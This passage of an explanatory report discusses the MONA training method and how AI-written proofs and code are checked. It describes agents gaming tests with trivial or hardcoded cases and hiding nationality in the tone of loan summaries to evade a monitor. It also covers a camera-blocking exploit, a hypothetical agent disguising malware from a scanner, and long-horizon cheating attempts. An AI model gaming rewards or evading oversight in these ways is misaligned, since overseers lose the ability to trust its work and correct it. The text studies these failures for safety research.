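In the programming setting, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The ordinary agent learned to write very easy tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned higher rewards, but the MONA agents did better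 on tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

In the loan setting, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented data in which the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time and their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

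The ordinary agent scored nearly 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, it described an "extremely low margin". When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change made no real difference to its score.

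In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still did not mention it. The researchers suspected that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. If so, removing the penalty would not have been enough to make the bias visible.

The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game on a 4×4 grid. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in could earn almost twice as much. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released results for agents that used neural networks. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of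 the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Training with MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that had started out always cheating, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

These results are strong, but the researchers designed the tasks to make cheating easy to learn and observe. In a fourth setting, two agents could earn more by taking turns to win auctions at very low prices. Ordinary training sometimes led the agents to try this, but they always went back to normal bidding. The researchers suspected a problem with the training setup and left the auctions out of their main results.

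### The limits of the overseer's foresight

In 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. In Go the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising strategy that wins is a good one. In most other work, a surprising strategy with a high reward might be brilliant or might exploit a faulty measure. Because the overseer may be unable to tell which, MONA gives up some brilliant strategies to avoid harmful ones.

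They reply that an overseer only needs to recognise a good action, which is often easier than thinking of it. The agent can explain its proposal, and the overseer can spend far longer judging an action during training than would be practical in use. The approval doesn't have to be perfect either. When they added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent could still learn the intended behaviour if training looked several moves ahead, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back.

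Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, expected a much greater loss of capability. He thought it was "potentially infinite" for very advanced AI, meaning that a system trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. His estimate assumes that such AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and he said it might not apply to language models.

In the comments on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one reader worried that an agent would learn actions that impressed its judges but achieved nothing. One of the researchers replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book", but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. This reply is convincing for a website, where mistakes are obvious and easy to reverse, but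 less convincing for a research project, where a bad decision may look reasonable for months.

### Cheating in a single step

MONA does not stop an agent from cheating within a single action. In the programming setting, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers used a separate penalty for long programs so that this cheating would not earn more reward.

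They propose making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. That may be difficult with a highly capable agent, which could do a lot of damage in one step. Small steps also take more work to oversee, and someone who approves each of 50 small changes may miss their combined effect.

Because approval depends on how an action looks, training also encourages the agent to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expected the agent's explanations to become manipulative and even false where the overseer couldn't check them. He still thought this much less dangerous than rewarding an agent for gaining real-world power, a narrower problem that he agreed the method addressed.

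He was more worried that an agent might develop goals that nobody had rewarded. Such an agent could use one approved action to begin a harmful plan. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk. MONA removes one reason training might produce multi-step cheating, but it can't guarantee that an agent won't cheat.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer can judge an action better by trying it and seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting by giving each summary to a separate copy of the model that training did not change, and using the copy's decision to set the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to the tone.

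The automatic step labels used for maths have the same weakness because they depend on results. Under MONA, even a forecast can be a problem. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would raise the approval without anyone telling the overseer why.

Yet seeing the results can prevent other kinds of cheating. Chatbots often learn to tell people what they want to hear, because people rate those replies highly at the time. In 2025 Liang and others proposed showing raters a simulation of what would happen if the user followed the advice. That could expose flattery, which MONA would not prevent because flattery takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues preferred to keep results out of the approval and use other methods against single-step cheating. Their loan experiment supports that choice where an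 agent can influence how later results come about, but a developer whose main problem is flattery has a good reason to show raters simulated results.

### Tests since 2025

A practical overseer would probably be a trained model, since people can't judge every action of a large number of agents. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox by replacing the perfect approval with simple models trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

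This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has few opportunities to cheat. Most of Heath's results also came from a single run of each version. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to exploit the approval model's mistakes.

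Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still watch for cheating and correct the rewards when they found it. They expected this to fail with more capable agents. Suppose an agent trained to make money starts sending malicious software and is penalised when a scanner detects it. Ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. MONA would give the agent no reason to do this unless compression itself looked useful to the overseer.

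Agents have since attempted much longer tricks than those in the original experiments. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, agents tried to cheat in ways that took more than 30 steps. These attempts used only 5% to 45% as much text as honest work on the same tasks. The researchers found at least one attempt on 15 of the 20 tasks they audited, but none of the successful exploits earned a reward.

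That makes the problem more pressing than it was in early 2025, but the evidence for MONA still comes from small models, two-step tasks and a simple game. Its developers said they had first tried more realistic settings, but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected this to have become easier, but the core team had moved on to other projects. A useful next test would be to train a leading model on long programming tasks, chosen without regard to how easy they are to cheat on, and measure how much less useful work it does under MONA.

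## Accepting AI-written proofs and code

Most people who receive a finished proof or program from an AI system have no control over how the developer trained the system, and they have to decide what to inspect before relying on the work. A computer can now check every step of a mathematical proof, so a recipient doesn't need to know how the AI system found it. Code is harder to accept because the usual tests cover only some of what can go wrong.

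### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any fails. Subramanian's notes on an MIT lecture, *Lean* (2026), describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same checks whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search.

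Lean checks the steps of a proof, as an engineer might check a colleague's beam calculation, but Lean's check is more conclusive. Even a flawless beam calculation depends on assumptions about the steel that could be wrong, while valid steps from accepted axioms are enough to establish a mathematical result. Language models also write good proofs in ordinary prose, but a person or another model has to grade those and may miss a flaw.

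The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of a soundness bug, a fault that could let the kernel accept an invalid proof. Rechecking the proof with a kernel that other programmers wrote separately helps, although separately written programs can share mistakes, as the 27 versions in the aircraft software experiment did.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

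The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post's formal version looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false.

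If a theorem is misstated in a way that makes it impossible to prove, Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, but anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. A misstatement that makes the theorem true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, which both Lean's kernel and a separate one accepted. The proof is valid because the statement concerns a number system that contains only 0. Every numeral in that system stands for 0, so 2 + 2 and 5 are equal.

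Sonny made six misleading files in all, and Lean reported that each had built successfully:

| What the file did | What it appeared to prove | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Used a number system that contains only 0 | 2 + 2 = 5 | Reading the statement |
| Redefined the plus sign to add an extra 1 | 2 + 2 = 5 | Reading the definitions |
| Left out the condition that a prime must be at least 2 | 1 is prime | Reading the definitions |
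| Added "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | 2 + 2 = 5 | Listing the axioms |
| Put a placeholder where the proof should be | 2 + 2 = 5 | A warning, or listing the axioms |
| Switched off the kernel's check | 2 + 2 = 5 | Checking the stored proof again |

Lean can list every axiom (a statement assumed without proof) that a proof depends on, and Sonny's strictest check allowed only three standard ones. Both that check and rechecking the stored proof are automatic. But no automatic check caught the first three files in the table, because nothing was wrong with their logic. Someone had to read them to notice that they did not mean what they seemed to mean.

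### How much there is to read

Some formal statements take much more work to read than others. One of the most important results in OpenAI's October 2026 release concerns where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of prime numbers, can equal zero. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the result's formal statement is nine lines long. It uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose contents human experts check carefully. A mathematician who knows Lean can read nine lines closely, however long the proof is.

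Other statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 additional lines of code. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a large class of mathematical structures. The definitions that determine what Axiom's version means take up about 5,600 lines. As of November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's 26 exceptional groups.

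Xena treats the proof itself as the strongest evidence that this statement is right. If the programmers had defined one of those groups incorrectly, the list would probably be missing a real group, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof could still pass if a definition let in too many groups, because that would make the list longer and the theorem easier to prove.

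### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues, and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* included summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so readers couldn't examine how the model had found most of its proofs. They didn't need this information to accept a proof that Lean had checked, but they had to judge the others from the written argument alone.

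Xena estimated that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the Lean files did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The accompanying Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside a paper might easily assume that it covered the main theorem.

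Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not checked this systematically for many of the papers, though its author had no reason to expect any to fail.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena notes that none of the three came with Lean code, so Lean had not checked their proofs.

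None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. That is what one would expect if Lean works, but the withdrawals alone are weak evidence that it does. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time (0.55³). These three were also not independent, because the same mistake led to all three withdrawals. The better reason to trust the checked papers is that Lean's kernel would have rejected an inference with the wrong sign.

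OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors. A mistake in one paper can affect others in the release because the papers build on each other. For example, the 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other papers in the release. A complete Lean proof would have to include those papers' results or list them as assumptions.

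Another OpenAI release, dated 4 December, shows why the exact statement matters even when a proof is sound. Mathematicians had long asked whether a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere could differ from the standard sphere in its smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture that there are none. But OpenAI's six papers also state that there are infinitely many, which does not follow from the existence of one.

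### When the answer key is wrong

The proof assistant Lean can verify a proof without an answer key, but most checks of AI work outside mathematics need one. Answer keys can contain errors, and those errors matter more as the AI systems being graded improve.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers rather than formulas so that a program could grade them, because the same formula can be written in many equivalent forms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, for less than $3 each on average.

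Astra's first score was in the high eighties. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a post about what happened next by Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the project. When the researchers looked into the apparent mistakes, the models, especially Astra, defended their answers. The researchers went back to the experts, several of whom found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. Correcting the answer key raised Astra's score. Two questions also left a convention unspecified, so the researchers changed the grading to accept the different choices the models had made.

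An answer key that is accurate enough to grade a weak model can have too many errors to grade a strong one. In an invented example, the key is wrong on 10% of problems, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's and never produce the same wrong answer. If the model is wrong 30% of the time, it and the key will disagree on 370 of 1,000 problems, and the model will be right in 70 of those disagreements, or 19%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, they will disagree on 118 problems, and the model will be right in 98, or 83%.

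Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found something similar on a larger scale. Physicists audited 152 questions from three collections of textbook and exam problems, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt according to the original grading. They decided that the model had made a real mistake on only four. In the rest, the question or its official answer was faulty, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no marks for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had √6*P*/18, which is equal to it.

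On another collection, CMT-Benchmark, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

Rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal a wrong answer that the model and the answer key share, which might happen if both relied on the same mistaken formula in a published paper. To find such errors, someone would have to recheck a sample of the answers on which they agree.

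### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually check code by running automated tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares the output with the correct one, so a set of tests is another kind of answer key. But a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about things that tests don't measure, because they will have to understand and modify the code for years.

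METR compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it was ready to accept as it stood. Common problems were missing tests and documentation, poor formatting and code that was hard to follow. Fixing a solution that had passed would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

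None of the solutions that passed was ready, but only about seven passed. By the formula PCAST used for fingerprint examiners, the true share of such solutions that are ready could still be as high as about 35%.

METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real programming problems with tests that grade solutions automatically. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 solutions by AI agents and decided whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted.

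The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower on average than they did on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

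The agents in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far better, so the rates are a poor guide to what a maintainer would find today. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would. But better agents don't change what a test measures. For example, a program with no documentation can pass all its tests if none of them checks for documentation.

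Tests also leave out most inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. The tests may cover a few hundred. Maintainers who read the code may notice that it mishandles an empty file or a negative number, but they can miss rare cases too. For aircraft software, DO-178C reduces the risk of missed errors by requiring reviews as well as tests.

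### Proving that code is correct

A formal proof can cover every input at once. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes in the talk *Lean* how the new version passed zlib's tests and how the AI system then proved it correct for every possible input.

What "correct" means again depends on the formal statement. Suppose the theorem is that compressing a file and then decompressing it always gives back the original. That is a sensible requirement, but a program that copied every file unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. Whoever accepts the proof has to decide whether the theorem covers everything that matters, just as a maintainer has to decide whether the tests do.

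In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that, in work with its partner Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. In some cases Claude found and fixed bugs before completing the proof, so those proofs apply to the repaired code and not to copies already in use.

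The properties are narrower than "formally verified" might suggest. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a computer.

This is a much stronger guarantee than passing ordinary tests, because it covers every input up to the limit. But each condition in the statement excludes something:

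- The program has one thread, which means that it does one thing at a time. Programs that do several things at once can fail in other ways.
- The proof covers the test programs, so it may not apply to a product that uses the library differently.
- It does not cover inputs above the size limit.
- A program without memory errors can still give wrong answers or reveal a password.

A company that uses the library would need to check whether its product meets these conditions. If the product accepts larger inputs than the proof covers, the company could extend the proof or reject the larger inputs before they reach the library.

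### What each inspection costs

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In mathematics, *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) compares an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page with the 17 hours OpenAI needed for the Lean verification of its Navier–Stokes proof about fluid flow. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one measures a person's work and the newer one leaves out the computing power OpenAI used. Still, the cost has plainly fallen a great deal. OpenAI estimated that finding an average result in its October release took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000.

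Rechecking a finished proof usually takes less work than writing it, but it is not always easy. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of code. Xena's author tried to check it on a computer that ran out of memory, and refused to vouch for it until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

| Inspection | Main cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
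|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing an answer with a key | An expert's time to prepare the key | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning, and mistakes in the key |
| Running tests | Writing the tests | Failures on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Review by a maintainer | A skilled programmer's time | Poor design and missing documentation | Failures on rare inputs |
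| Checking a formal proof | Computing power | Invalid inferences | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Reading the formal statement | An expert's time, for anything from nine lines to thousands | Wrong definitions and missing conditions | Whatever the reader overlooks |

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing formal proofs, but people still have to decide whether the statement being proved is the one they want. AI systems could help by explaining definitions or looking for cases where a statement gives an absurd result, such as 1 counting as prime. But if the same system wrote both the statement and the explanation, it might make the same mistake in both.

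Someone who receives a formal proof from an AI system should start with the theorem and its definitions, since there is no point in checking a proof of the wrong statement. They should then list the axioms it uses and run the check themselves, on a computer isolated from anything important, because AI-written code could in principle delete files while it compiles. If the proof concerns software, they also need to make sure the version they install is the one the proof covers.
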